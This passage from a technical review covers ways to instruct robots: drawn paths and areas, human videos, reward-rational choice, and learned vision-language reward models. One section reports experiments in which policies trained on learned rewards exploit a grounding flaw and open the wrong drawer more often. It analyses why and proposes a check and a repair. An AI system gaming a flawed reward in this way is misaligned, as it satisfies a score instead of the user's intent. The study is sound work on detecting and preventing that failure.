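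### Why the flat path failed at the chair

A flat drawing loses depth because the projection keeps only the ratios of a point's horizontal and vertical offsets to its depth, X/Z and Y/Z. If the camera points straight ahead, a gripper 1 m away and 30 cm below the line of sight appears at the same height in the image as one 1.2 m away and 36 cm below it, since Y/Z is 0.3 in both cases. A line that ends there could mean either position.

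On a familiar counter, the policy can rely on what it has learned about how high objects usually are. But the robot had never picked anything up from a chair, and an error of a few centimetres is enough to miss an object. The flat version, which has no height information, failed in all eight chair scenes. In another example, both versions received the same path, and the one with height lifted the object while the flat one moved it farther from the camera.

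Even the version with height succeeded in only three of the eight chair scenes. Going by the number of scenes listed for each skill, it succeeded in 39 of 58 scenes overall, compared with 29 for the version without height, and seven of the ten extra successes came from pushing the swivel chair. Height seemed to make restocking a drawer worse, but the difference was only three scenes out of 12.

Later systems deal with the missing depth in different ways. *VLM-TDP* (2025) uses a 3D path made of small cubes, which includes height but would be awkward to draw on a flat screen. *WorldSketch* uses depth measurements to place the marked points in 3D, then checks whether each mark lies on a surface, floats in free space or is hidden behind something.

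Zhong, Peng and Vishwanath (2026), in *GT-VLA*, kept the flat path but sometimes removed it during training so that the policy would also learn to rely on the scene. They also found that picking something up and putting it down can produce nearly the same line, so their system uses a separate action network for each skill.

RT-Trajectory also needs a calibrated camera, one whose focal length and position relative to the arm are known. Neither the camera nor the robot's base can move during an episode, because the path is fixed to the first image. If the robot rolled forward, a line that had passed through the cup would pass beside it.

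### Four ways to supply a path

With the drawing tool, a person drags the mouse across the robot's camera image and clicks where the gripper should close or open. They can also enter heights for a few points, and the program fills in the heights between them. This is practical, but the person has to estimate how high the gripper should be.

A path can also come from a first-person video of someone doing the task. As in HumanEgo, the thumb and index finger serve as the gripper's jaws, and a depth map gives their distance from the camera. In the tests, someone still had to manually mark when grasping and releasing occurred. This method keeps much less of the video than systems that take the whole recording as their instruction.

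In the third method, a language model writes code that produces a series of gripper positions from a description of the objects. Finally, an image-generating model can draw the path directly, though Gu and colleagues report only examples and no success rates.

They compared the policy with a conventional planner that simply moved the gripper through the given positions:

| Source of the path and task | Planner | Flat path | Path with height |
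|---|---|---|---|
| Human video, picking up objects | 42% | 94% | 100% |
| Human video, folding a towel | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Language model's code, picking up objects | 83% | 89% | 89% |
| Language model's code, opening a drawer | 71% | 60% | 60% |

The policy helped most with the shaky paths from human videos, probably because it could adjust its grasp to the objects in front of it. The language model's paths were straight and precise, which suited the planner. The planner also did better at opening drawers.

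The policy can also leave the path after a mistake. In one attempt, it failed to open a drawer by the handle, so it gripped the drawer's edge and pulled that instead. But the user can't mark a part of the path that the robot must follow exactly, such as the detour around a vase.

### Strokes on a photograph

Cleaning tasks are better suited to flat drawings because the floor or tabletop determines the height. *AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lets people draw paths and areas on a photograph of a room and add a few words if they wish. It needs no map of the home. If the system has the camera's details and can identify four points on the floor or table, it can convert distances in the photograph into metres. Otherwise it roughly estimates them from the size of the image.

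The program first divides each stroke into short segments. A new segment starts where the line turns by more than 30° or the current segment reaches about half a metre. One network then describes the segment's shape, including its ends and corners, while others process the photograph and the words. To connect the segment to the scene, the system divides the photograph into 196 patches and gives patch p the weight

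αₚ = exp(eₚ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

where eₚ measures how relevant the patch is to the segment and the sum runs over all the patches. A segment drawn across a rug should therefore give the rug's patches large weights. The system combines the weighted patches with the segment's shape, a summary of the whole photograph and the words into one task representation.

A classifier uses this representation to choose one of seven general commands for each segment: go forward, turn 45° or 90° in either direction, check under something, or cover an area. A separate program translates the command for a particular robot. For example, "go forward" becomes a series of 5 cm steps, with a check for obstacles after each one, and "cover an area" becomes a zigzag. *CrossTracer* (2026) describes a similar division for navigation, in which a model proposes a path in the image and a later stage adapts it to the robot's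 body.

This translation solves part of the correspondence problem, but the robot's body still limits which drawings it can follow. By default, the robot goes under furniture only if it has at least 1 m of clearance, because the mop and its arm need about 85 cm. That would rule out most dining tables, although the team's simulated example shows a robot driving under one.

### Errors on longer drawings

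Yang and colleagues tested the system on a collection of annotated household tasks, and human evaluators judged the results. An attempt could count as complete even if the robot strayed from the drawn path, so the researchers also counted how often it completed the task while staying close to the path.

| Corners in the drawing | Task completed | Completed along the drawn path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 74.6% | 62.5% |
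| 3 to 5 | 60.2% | 47.9% |
| 6 or more | 46.7% | 33.5% |

The robot succeeded on about 84% of individual segments, regardless of the drawing's length. But small errors added up, and 58% of the failures on long drawings occurred in the final third. Allowing finer turns helped the robot stay on the line but required more commands, which slightly lowered the completion rate.

The drawing contributed much more than the user's words. Overall completion fell from 60.9% to 32.1% without the drawing and to 41.3% without a meaningful photograph. It fell only to 59.4% without the user's words, though the system still received a fixed text that explained the seven commands.

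On physical robots, the team demonstrated a single arm wiping part of a cluttered table and a two-armed mobile robot sweeping across a tabletop. These demonstrations show that the same kind of drawing can direct quite different machines, but the team gives no success rates.

### A study with 32 people

The only success rates on physical robots come from the user study. After a short tutorial, each person used a tablet to specify two tasks: mopping around a table, and wiping part of a table while avoiding a cup.

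| Group | People | Time to specify a task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 to 80 | 10 | 62.5 s | 90.0% |
| Asked to communicate without words | 8 | 55.1 s | 93.8% |
| Little experience with technology | 7 | 68.3 s | 85.7% |
| Comparison group, familiar with technology | 7 | 49.8 s | 96.4% |

These are good results for people with no robotics training, though the groups are small. If each person did each task once, the first three rates correspond to 18 of 20, 15 of 16 and 12 of 14 tasks. The fourth doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 14, so the team may have counted attempts differently for that group. The people who communicated without words were simulating a speech impairment, so the study doesn't show how well the system works for people who have one.

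The evidence that drawing is better than other interfaces is weak. In their introduction, Yang and colleagues report that 92% of older participants could specify a cleaning task by drawing within three attempts, compared with 48% with a conventional tablet interface of buttons and menus. But their account of the study doesn't describe this second interface or give results for it. The study had ten older participants, so the percentage who succeeded should be a multiple of ten. The figures may come from another test, but the paper doesn't describe one.

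### Marks that the robot's model draws

The robot's own model can also draw the marks, which lets a person check the plan before the robot moves. In *Action-Sketcher* (Tan, Co and colleagues, 2026), the model divides a task into steps and marks the camera image for each step. A box shows which object to use, points show where to touch or aim, and arrows show how to move or turn.

If the task is to pour tea, for example, the model might put one point on the teapot's handle and others on the spout and the cup. An arrow from the spout to the cup shows where to move the teapot, and a curved arrow shows how to tilt it. If the first arrow leads to the wrong cup, a person can move the arrow before the robot pours.

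Tan and colleagues found that 61% of failures came from incorrect marks. When a person could pause the robot and correct them, the average share of steps completed rose on all three physical tasks:

| Task | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a table | 52.0% | 75.0% |
| Pouring tea | 27.6% | 44.0% |
| Picking up and placing objects | 67.0% | 85.5% |

The corrections clearly helped, but the robot still failed to complete more than half the steps in pouring tea, so the team's description of the results as near perfect doesn't fit that task. A person can correct only what the marks show, and an arrow doesn't show whether the robot will grip the handle firmly enough.

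Drawing a plan also takes time. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) warn in *MolmoAct2* that robots can become too slow to react if they generate a detailed plan before every action. Action-Sketcher limits the delay by making new marks only when needed, such as at the start of a step, after an error or when a person intervenes.

The person can also replace the robot's planned path with a new one. In *MolmoAct*, Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) told a robot to pick up a bowl when there were two. After the model had planned a path to one bowl, a person redirected it to the other, either by drawing a new path or by giving a new instruction in words. Drawing gave a success score of 75%, 33 percentage points higher than the new instruction. The test covered only this task, with 15 trials for each method.

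### What the person has to know

Someone who draws the finished scene needs to know very little about the robot. They must decide where the cup should go and draw it clearly from the camera's viewpoint, which is difficult without a photograph to trace. The robot works out how to get the cup there.

A path takes less drawing skill, since a wobbly line is often good enough, but the person has to think about how the gripper will move. The line represents the centre of the gripper, so it has to leave room for the fingers and the rest of the arm. The person also has to choose where the gripper should close and, in the version with height, how high it should be. Gu and colleagues found that placing something on a high surface worked better when the path rose above the surface and then came down. A new user might discover this only after the robot fails.

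Drawing an area on the floor requires less of this knowledge, because the robot plans its own zigzag path. The person still needs to know what tool the robot is holding and roughly where it can fit.

A drawn path or area doesn't show what counts as success. A robot can fail to grasp the cup and still follow the whole line, or mop the whole marked area and leave a stain. Someone who wants the cup carried around the vase and left upright on the table would have to specify both the route and the result.

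## Learned rewards that score a robot's video against an instruction

A camera can usually show whether a cup reached the table, even if the user never defined success. A learned reward model is a network that takes a video of the robot's attempt and scores how well it fulfils an instruction such as "put the cup on the table". The robot then trains on these scores by reinforcement learning. The model serves as the reward function, so nobody has to write a new formula for each task.

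Cui and colleagues' similarity score was a simple version of this idea that used networks never trained on robot tasks. Researchers have since trained networks specifically to judge robots. The resulting scores have clearly improved how physical robots perform, but a robot can also learn from them to open the wrong drawer.

### Rewards learned from videos of people

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a network to estimate whether two videos show the same task. If R(a, b) is its estimate for videos a and b, between 0 and 1, training makes the following as large as possible on average:

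log R(d, d′) + log(1 − R(d, e))

Videos d and d′ show the same task, and e shows a different one. Each can show a person or a robot, so the network has to learn what a hand closing a door has in common with a gripper closing one. The human videos came from a public collection of about 221,000 short clips labelled by action.

To use the network, a person supplies one video of the task. A second network predicts what the camera would record for each of many possible sequences of robot movements. The robot carries out the sequence whose predicted video best matches the person's video.

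Chen and colleagues trained the reward on videos of a physical arm in a scene with a file cabinet, then replaced the cabinet with a toy kitchen. When the training data also included human videos of six actions, the arm closed the kitchen door in 13 of 20 trials. With robot videos only, it succeeded in 5 trials, no better than random movements. Human videos also helped with a task missing from the training data, pushing a tissue box to the left. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with them and at most 8 without them. Human videos of 12 actions helped less than videos of six. The team tested only coarse tasks like these.

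Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, did not train a reward model at all. They took a network that had already learned from described clips of everyday activities and used it to compute one embedding of the robot's whole attempt, z_attempt, and another of a written instruction or a single demonstration video, z_goal. The robot received no reward until the end of the attempt, when it received

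z_goal · z_attempt

which is larger when the two embeddings are more alike.

This worked on several simulated tasks, but the robot also copied details that didn't matter. In one demonstration, the arm twirled its wrist while opening a hinged cabinet. The trained robot twirled too, missed the handle and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. The reward over-specified the goal by including the twirl. Sontakke and colleagues also used the simulator's true reward to choose the best version of each trained policy, and they acknowledge that a physical robot would need a person to make that choice.

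### A score from 1 to 5

Newer reward models start from vision-language models. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained two such models to score a video of a whole attempt from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, 3 means good progress with a major requirement missing, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. In simulation, policies learned faster when the reward was an estimate of progress than when it was an estimate of success or failure.

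The main obstacle was a lack of recorded failures. Most public robot recordings are demonstrations, and a network trained only on successes could give every video a 5. Lee and colleagues created failures from successful recordings by changing the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short while keeping the original instruction. They used other AI models to write the new instructions and reject examples whose score didn't fit. Together with real attempts that people had scored, this produced 45,072 training examples.

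On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the larger model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.665 points on average. This was the lowest error among the 22 models tested, slightly better than GPT-5 mini's 0.691, though none of these models is recent as of late 2026. Without the created failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Accuracy also varied widely between robots, and RoboReward 8B was off by 1.394 points on recordings of one two-armed robot.

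The team then used the scores to train a physical arm on two tasks and ran 20 test trials for each result. For comparison, they also trained it on a person's judgement of each attempt and on scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
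| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward provided most of the benefit of a human judge, especially for the drawer. The Gemini model's mistakes help explain its weaker results. In one attempt, the gripper dropped to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and the arm had dragged the box backwards. It gave another attempt only 2, although the drawer was open, and gave full marks to an attempt in which the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel.

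Scoring a mistake too high is worse than scoring a correct action too low, because the robot will repeat the mistake rather than just learn more slowly.

### Learning from failed attempts

*Robometer* (March 2026) can learn from real failures that nobody has scored. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained it on more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot. For a successful demonstration with T frames, the correct progress at frame t is taken to be t/T, so the halfway point counts as 50%. This formula doesn't work for a failed attempt, because the robot may make progress and then lose it, for example by picking up a marker and dropping it.

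It is much easier to say which of two attempts is better. The team therefore also trained the network to compare pairs of videos, which came from three sources:

- A successful attempt and a worse attempt at the same task.
- Two videos of different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them.
- A successful video and a version in which part of it runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

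Training minimises the sum of three losses, one for progress, one for these comparisons and one for recognising success. The trained network can score a single video frame by frame.

Liang and colleagues tested how well the network ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.31 when the network learned only progress, 0.54 when it also learned from comparisons and 0.64 with real failures added. The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50.

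Training a physical robot on Robometer's scores for up to 45 minutes also raised its success rate on a simple task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when it trained on RoboReward's scores. Robometer also determined when each attempt was over, so people only had to put the objects back.

RoboReward did worse because it often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. With Robometer, the robot learned to avoid moving the wrong object on this task, but a later test with a chest of drawers had a different result.

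### The middle drawer and the upper drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) had a simulated robot try to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. An attempt succeeded if this drawer ended up at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer started partly open. If the robot pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further and failed to open the middle one, the team counted a wrong-object failure.

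The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 new attempts. In some runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames from each attempt and the instruction "open the middle drawer". For comparison, other runs used the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The changes below are in percentage points.

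| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point change under true completion is small enough to be chance. The starting policy, cabinet and training method were the same in all four cases, so the learned rewards caused the increase in wrong-object failures. These failures increased in all five runs with Robometer's success estimate.

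Most of the new wrong-object failures, such as opening the wrong drawer, replaced other failures rather than successes. In runs from a second starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared outcomes from the same starting conditions before and after training on Robometer. Of the attempts that had previously failed in some other way, usually with little progress, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

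The team then took policies trained in simulation and ran them on a physical arm without further training. The real cabinet matched the simulated one in size and position. Each row shows 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training on Robometer, the physical robot opened the wrong drawer more often than it succeeded. The two trained policies' wrong-object rates differed by 14.2 points. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain (95% interval about 4 to 25 points). The evidence that success rose is weaker, since the interval for the 6.7-point gain includes zero.

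### Why both outcomes become more common

It seems odd that training on a score should increase a failure when successes score higher. The explanation comes from a standard model of training, which rewards high scores but charges a penalty for departing from the initial policy. Let τ be one complete attempt, r(τ) its score, and p₀(τ) and p(τ) its probabilities under the initial and trained policies. The trained policy maximises

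E[ r(τ) ] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here E is the average over attempts by the trained policy. KL(p ‖ p₀) is the average of log(p(τ)/p₀(τ)) over the same attempts. It is zero if the two policies behave identically and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty.

To find the best policy, define a new set of probabilities

q(τ) = p₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes them add up to 1. Rearranging this gives r(τ) = β log(q(τ)/p₀(τ)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms with p₀ cancel and leave

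β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ q)

Only the second part depends on the trained policy, and it is best when p equals q. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose β is 0.2, every success scores 0.60, every wrong-object failure scores 0.55, and every other failure scores 0.20. These scores are invented, but the initial rates come from the experiment.

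| Outcome | Initial rate | exp(score/β) | Product | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 20.09 | 3.45 | 46% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 15.64 | 2.21 | 29% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 2.72 | 1.87 | 25% |

Successes increase the most, but wrong-object failures also double because they replace some of the many lower-scoring failures. The average initial score is about 0.32, and with a large penalty, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average. To make wrong-object failures less common, the reward model therefore has to score them below the average of everything the robot currently does, not just slightly below a success.

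The invented scores are close to Robometer's actual averages, which were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. The real policies changed less than in this example, partly because the training method limited the size of each update. The formula is also an approximation, since it can only change how often the robot does things it already did.

Luo and colleagues tested the formula on 512 attempts by the initial policy, choosing β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. The formula gave increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over eight runs. For the second starting policy, it gave only half the measured gain in success. The formula seems to predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

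In the example, making the penalty small enough would solve the problem. With β = 0.02, about 94% of attempts would succeed and 6% would be wrong-object failures, because training would strongly favour even slightly higher scores. But this assumes that all successes score the same. Real scores vary, and training with such a small penalty favours whichever attempts score highest. Among nearly 21,000 attempts by the second starting policy and its trained versions, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures.

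The result appeared in a simpler kind of training, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. This was visible in the success rate, unlike in the main experiment.

### An accurate score that misses the wrong drawer

Researchers often test a reward model by checking how well it separates successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks quite good.

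However, the initial policy's 424 failures included 352 in which the robot hadn't opened the wrong drawer, and these were easy to recognise. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 for successes against these failures but only 0.539 for successes against the 72 wrong-object failures. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each type:

(352/424) · 0.914 + (72/424) · 0.539 ≈ 0.850

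A near-random result on the failures that matter most here therefore hardly affects the total. RoboReward found in simulation that more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. That may well hold in general, but average accuracy doesn't show which mistakes a particular robot will learn to exploit.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the word "middle" affected Robometer's scores by pairing the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", almost all scores fell close to zero, so the model distinguished between different kinds of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while those that opened only the top one averaged 0.60. RoboReward 8B also scored the middle drawer higher under this instruction. Neither model linked the words to the correct drawer, which is a failure of grounding.

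The training data probably explains part of it. Robometer's examples of a wrong instruction pair a video of one task with the instruction for another, and a network can often detect that mismatch without identifying which of three drawers an instruction refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples where the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

This kind of flaw is harder to fix than the one in Popov and colleagues' reward, which led an arm to flip a brick instead of lifting it. They could correct their formula, but a network with billions of parameters has no single line that someone could edit to specify the right drawer.

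### Predicting the problem before training

The formula uses only attempts by the initial policy, so researchers can use it to predict the problem before training. Luo and colleagues propose running this policy once on the test scenes, labelling each attempt's outcome and scoring the attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score above the average of the outcomes they could replace, training will probably make them more common. In their studies, this took 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label by watching the videos.

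They tested the check on nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. It was right in all nine, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In the most convincing test, a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position. The team therefore predicted more wrong-object stacks when a near-red decoy was in that position, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. In the two other arrangements tested, they predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero.

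The stacking test also shows that a user has to study how the initial policy chooses between objects before deciding which comparison the check should use. For the drawers, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so its score should be compared with the overall average. In stacking, the main choice is between two positions, so the team compared wrong-object stacks with correct ones. When the target was in the second position and the near-red decoy in the first, wrong-object stacks scored about 0.52, below the 0.73 for correct stacks. The overall average was 0.34, so the comparison used for the drawers would have given a false warning.

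The person also has to think of the failure in advance. If the labels include only "success" and "failure", the check can't reveal that the robot is about to open more wrong drawers.

### Putting the other drawers back

If the reward model can't tell which drawer the instruction means, a program can remove the other drawers' movements from the images. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues restored the scene at each of the eight moments that Robometer judges, moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the images again. Robometer then scored the new images. If the robot had opened the upper drawer instead of the one named, it now looked as if no drawer had moved.

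The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still averaged 0.61. The new overall average was 0.27. After training on these scores, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with true completion. In the stacking arrangement where wrong-object stacks had risen to 69%, such stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies.

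Two further tests support the explanation. When the team re-rendered the images without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still increased, so the new rendering alone wasn't responsible. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because nearly all the original successes had nudged another drawer slightly.

The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't be used on ordinary video of a physical robot. It also assumes that the instruction names everything that should move. If a box blocks the drawer, the robot has to push the box aside, but the program would put it back before scoring the attempt. Resetting objects would also hide damage: a robot that knocks over a vase while opening the drawer would get a full score, because the vase would be upright in the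 new images.

### When a learned score is worth using

Despite these problems, the case for learned rewards is good. In Luo and colleagues' main drawer experiments, success rose with every learned reward they used. In the two stacking arrangements where they predicted no problem, training on ordinary Robometer scores raised success to 88% and 84%. The physical robots trained by the RoboReward and Robometer teams also improved greatly.

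To get these gains on a new task, the user only had to type a sentence, and the model scored every attempt. For the drawers, a person would otherwise have had to judge 5,040 attempts per training run or find a way to measure how far the drawer had opened. This is easy to measure in a simulator, but a physical robot would need a sensor on the cabinet.

The alternative may take less work than it sounds, though. Luo and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise success from 384 labelled attempts at the drawer task and used its output as the reward. Starting from the second policy, this raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Robometer alone raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Multiplying the two scores gave no measurable improvement over the classifier alone.

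The simulator supplied those labels, but a person could probably label 384 videos in a day. That effort would be reasonable for a factory robot that will open the same drawer for years. But the classifier recognises only that one task, so a household robot that gets new instructions every day would need new labels for each one. A general reward model is much more practical in a home, provided someone checks what the robot does when the kitchen has three similar drawers.

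## What each source assumes about the match with the robot

The sources described so far depend on different assumptions about how they match the robot, as the table shows. The table counts a learned score as a source, although the user supplies only a sentence.

| Source | What it states | What it leaves out | What must match | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to page | Steps, ingredients and waiting times | Grips, forces and whatever the writer took for granted | Vocabulary, common sense, a normal kitchen | A step drops out because a word such as "saucepan" has no linked concept |
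| Manual or software tutorial | The order of steps, and which parts or buttons to use | How hard to push, and where a gripper fits | The exact product or program version | The robot builds a typical chair instead of this one |
| Cooking video turned into commands | Objects, verbs and their order | Force, amount and the reason for a step | Objects on the program's list, ordinary use of tools, the same starting state | The program misses the tofu and tells the robot to cut a bowl |
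| Human video in training | Hand movements, and rules visible in them | Grip (in some systems), force and purpose | A hand path that the robot can follow, similar cameras, related robot data | The videos add nothing, or the right object lands in the wrong container |
| Single video as instruction | Objects, order, route and timing | Which of these details matter | Viewpoint, pace, and objects that allow the same motion | The robot treats the video as a task label, or repeats the motions on an empty table |
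| Drawn scene | Final positions | The route, and often which way up | Camera viewpoint and scale, clear outlines | The can is in the right place but lying down |
| Drawn path or area | The gripper's route, or the area to cover | What counts as success, and height if the line is flat | A fixed camera, and room for the arm | The gripper follows the line and misses the object |
| Learned score | How well an attempt seems to fulfil a sentence | How to move | The model's link between words and objects | The robot opens the wrong drawer more often after training |

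Sources that show movement can depend heavily on the camera's viewpoint. Entangle's network labels each patch of the human video and of the robot's camera footage with its position in the picture, so the top left corner has the same label in both. When Xiang and colleagues gave the two videos separate position labels, average success on the seven simulated tasks fell from 69.5% to 48.8%, and the robot never stacked the three blocks. The network apparently relies on the hand and the gripper appearing in the same part of the picture. Kareer and colleagues found that the extra views from cameras on people's wrists helped with tidying the dresser and clearing the table, but not with the spice rack or the eggs.

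The person's movement must also have the same effect when the robot makes it. In one test, Xiang and colleagues used a video of a person lifting a cloth, moving it in a circle and tossing it toward a picture frame. With the version of Entangle trained with the extra loss, the robot turned its wrist much as the person did but failed to toss the cloth. Without that loss, it copied the circle only partly but tossed the cloth. These were single runs, so they show only that copying a movement closely can conflict with getting a good result.

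Text instructions depend less on the robot's body and more on shared knowledge. Cyc already linked about 11,000 concepts to WordNet, but that wasn't enough for the web pages that Tenorth and colleagues tested. A human reader might also take "You should warm the plates" as advice, but their program treated such sentences as commands because the robot's plan language couldn't express the difference.

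Manuals suit long tasks better than drawings do. Tie and colleagues point out that earlier work with drawn scenes and paths mostly covered simple tabletop tasks, whereas a manual also shows how a long task divides into steps. But their system assumes that no parts are missing, which may not be true of used furniture.

When Kareer and colleagues used human videos to train only the choice of subtasks, the robot sometimes responded to "put the necklace in the jewelry box" by putting the necklace in the dresser organiser. Someone who hadn't heard the command could mistake this failure for success, because the dresser would look tidy.

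### A choice from a set of options

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a formal account that covers many of these sources. It treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and calculates which reward functions would make that choice likely. Someone comparing two recorded attempts chooses between those two, while someone demonstrating a task chooses from all the movements they could have made. Nobody lists those movements, so the robot's designer has to guess them.

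A reward function scores robot behaviour, so it can't directly score a sentence or the press of a button. Jeon and colleagues therefore use a grounding function ψ, which maps each option a person has to something the robot could do. For example, a person can press the robot's off button or leave it alone. Pressing it maps to staying still from that moment on, and leaving it alone maps to finishing the planned movement. If the person presses the button, that is evidence that staying still has the higher reward.

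The probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c is

P(c | r) = exp( β · r(ψ(c)) ) / Σ exp( β · r(ψ(c′)) )

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in the choice set. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and with a very large β they almost always choose the best. By Bayes' rule, the robot's new belief in r is proportional to P(c | r) times its earlier belief.

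Most of the systems in the table turn a source into a plan, movements or a score without calculating such beliefs. The formula is still useful for them because it shows what a designer has to assume about the person.

### The cup beside the plate

Suppose a video shows someone putting a cup beside a plate, which is one of two places on the table where it could go. Under reward 1, both places are equally good. Under reward 2, the cup is worth 1 beside the plate and 0 in the other place. The robot initially gives each reward a probability of 50%, and β is 2.

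If reward 1 is right, the person picks a place at random and chooses the one beside the plate half the time. If reward 2 is right, the probability is

e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88

The robot's belief in reward 2 therefore rises to

0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50) ≈ 64%

Now suppose the person could reach only the place beside the plate. They would have put the cup there under either reward, so the video contains no evidence about which is right, and the belief should stay at 50%. If the designer assumed the person could reach both places, the belief still rises to 64%, and the robot wrongly treats the cup's position as evidence of what the person wanted.

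More videos of the same table make this worse. After five, the belief reaches 94%, although it should still be 50%. With ten assumed places instead of two, a single video raises the belief to 82%. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the options are only implicit, the designer may get them wrong, and the robot may then infer the wrong reward.

### Where the formula fits and where it strains

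Written instructions fit well. The options are the things the user might have said, and each one maps to all the behaviour consistent with it. Suppose the user says "put the cup on the table" when they could have said "put the cup beside the plate". Under reward 2, a robot that picks a place at random from those the instruction allows earns 0.5 on average with the first instruction and 1 with the second. A user with that reward would therefore choose the first only 27% of the time, compared with 50% under reward 1. The robot's belief in reward 2 falls from 50% to 35%, because someone who cared about the plate would probably have mentioned it.

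A drawing of the finished scene doesn't offer this way out, because its choice set has no option for "anywhere on the table".

Drawn paths also fit. A line maps to all the arm movements that would look like it from the camera. When a person replaces the robot's planned path, the choice set can be just the two paths, and the new one presumably has the higher reward.

Jeon and colleagues map a demonstration to itself, which works when someone moves the robot's own arm by hand. A video of a person using their own hand is harder to fit, because ψ must first map the person's movements to movements the robot can make, which is known as the correspondence problem.

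Public videos and web pages fit the formula even less well, because the people who made them weren't choosing on behalf of this user. A cook on YouTube may use a cleaver because the other knives were dirty. The user chose only the video, and if they took the first search result, that choice is very little evidence of what they want. In videos recorded for training, people followed the researchers' instructions, such as putting brown eggs in the right-hand carton, regardless of their own preferences.

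Sometimes there is no demonstrator. Xiang and colleagues gave their robot a computer-generated video of a left hand pushing a pen holder forward and a right hand gathering three pens beside it, and the robot carried out both steps. Any intent behind those movements came from whoever requested the video, and some of the details may have come from the generator instead.

Learned scores fit the formula only partly. Comparing two attempts is the formula's simplest case, but a program made many of Robometer's training pairs. The labels on those pairs reflect a programmer's rule about what counts as worse.

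The type of source a person chooses can also be evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues note that a person who switches a robot off chose not to correct its movement or give it an instruction, and they propose treating that choice as evidence too. By the same reasoning, someone who draws a path when they could have drawn the finished scene probably cares about the route.

### Different rewards for the same behaviour

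Even with the right choice set, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and Ng and Russell (2000) found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that a large set of reward functions can make the observed policy optimal. They called this degeneracy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which fits anything a person does because every policy is optimal under it.

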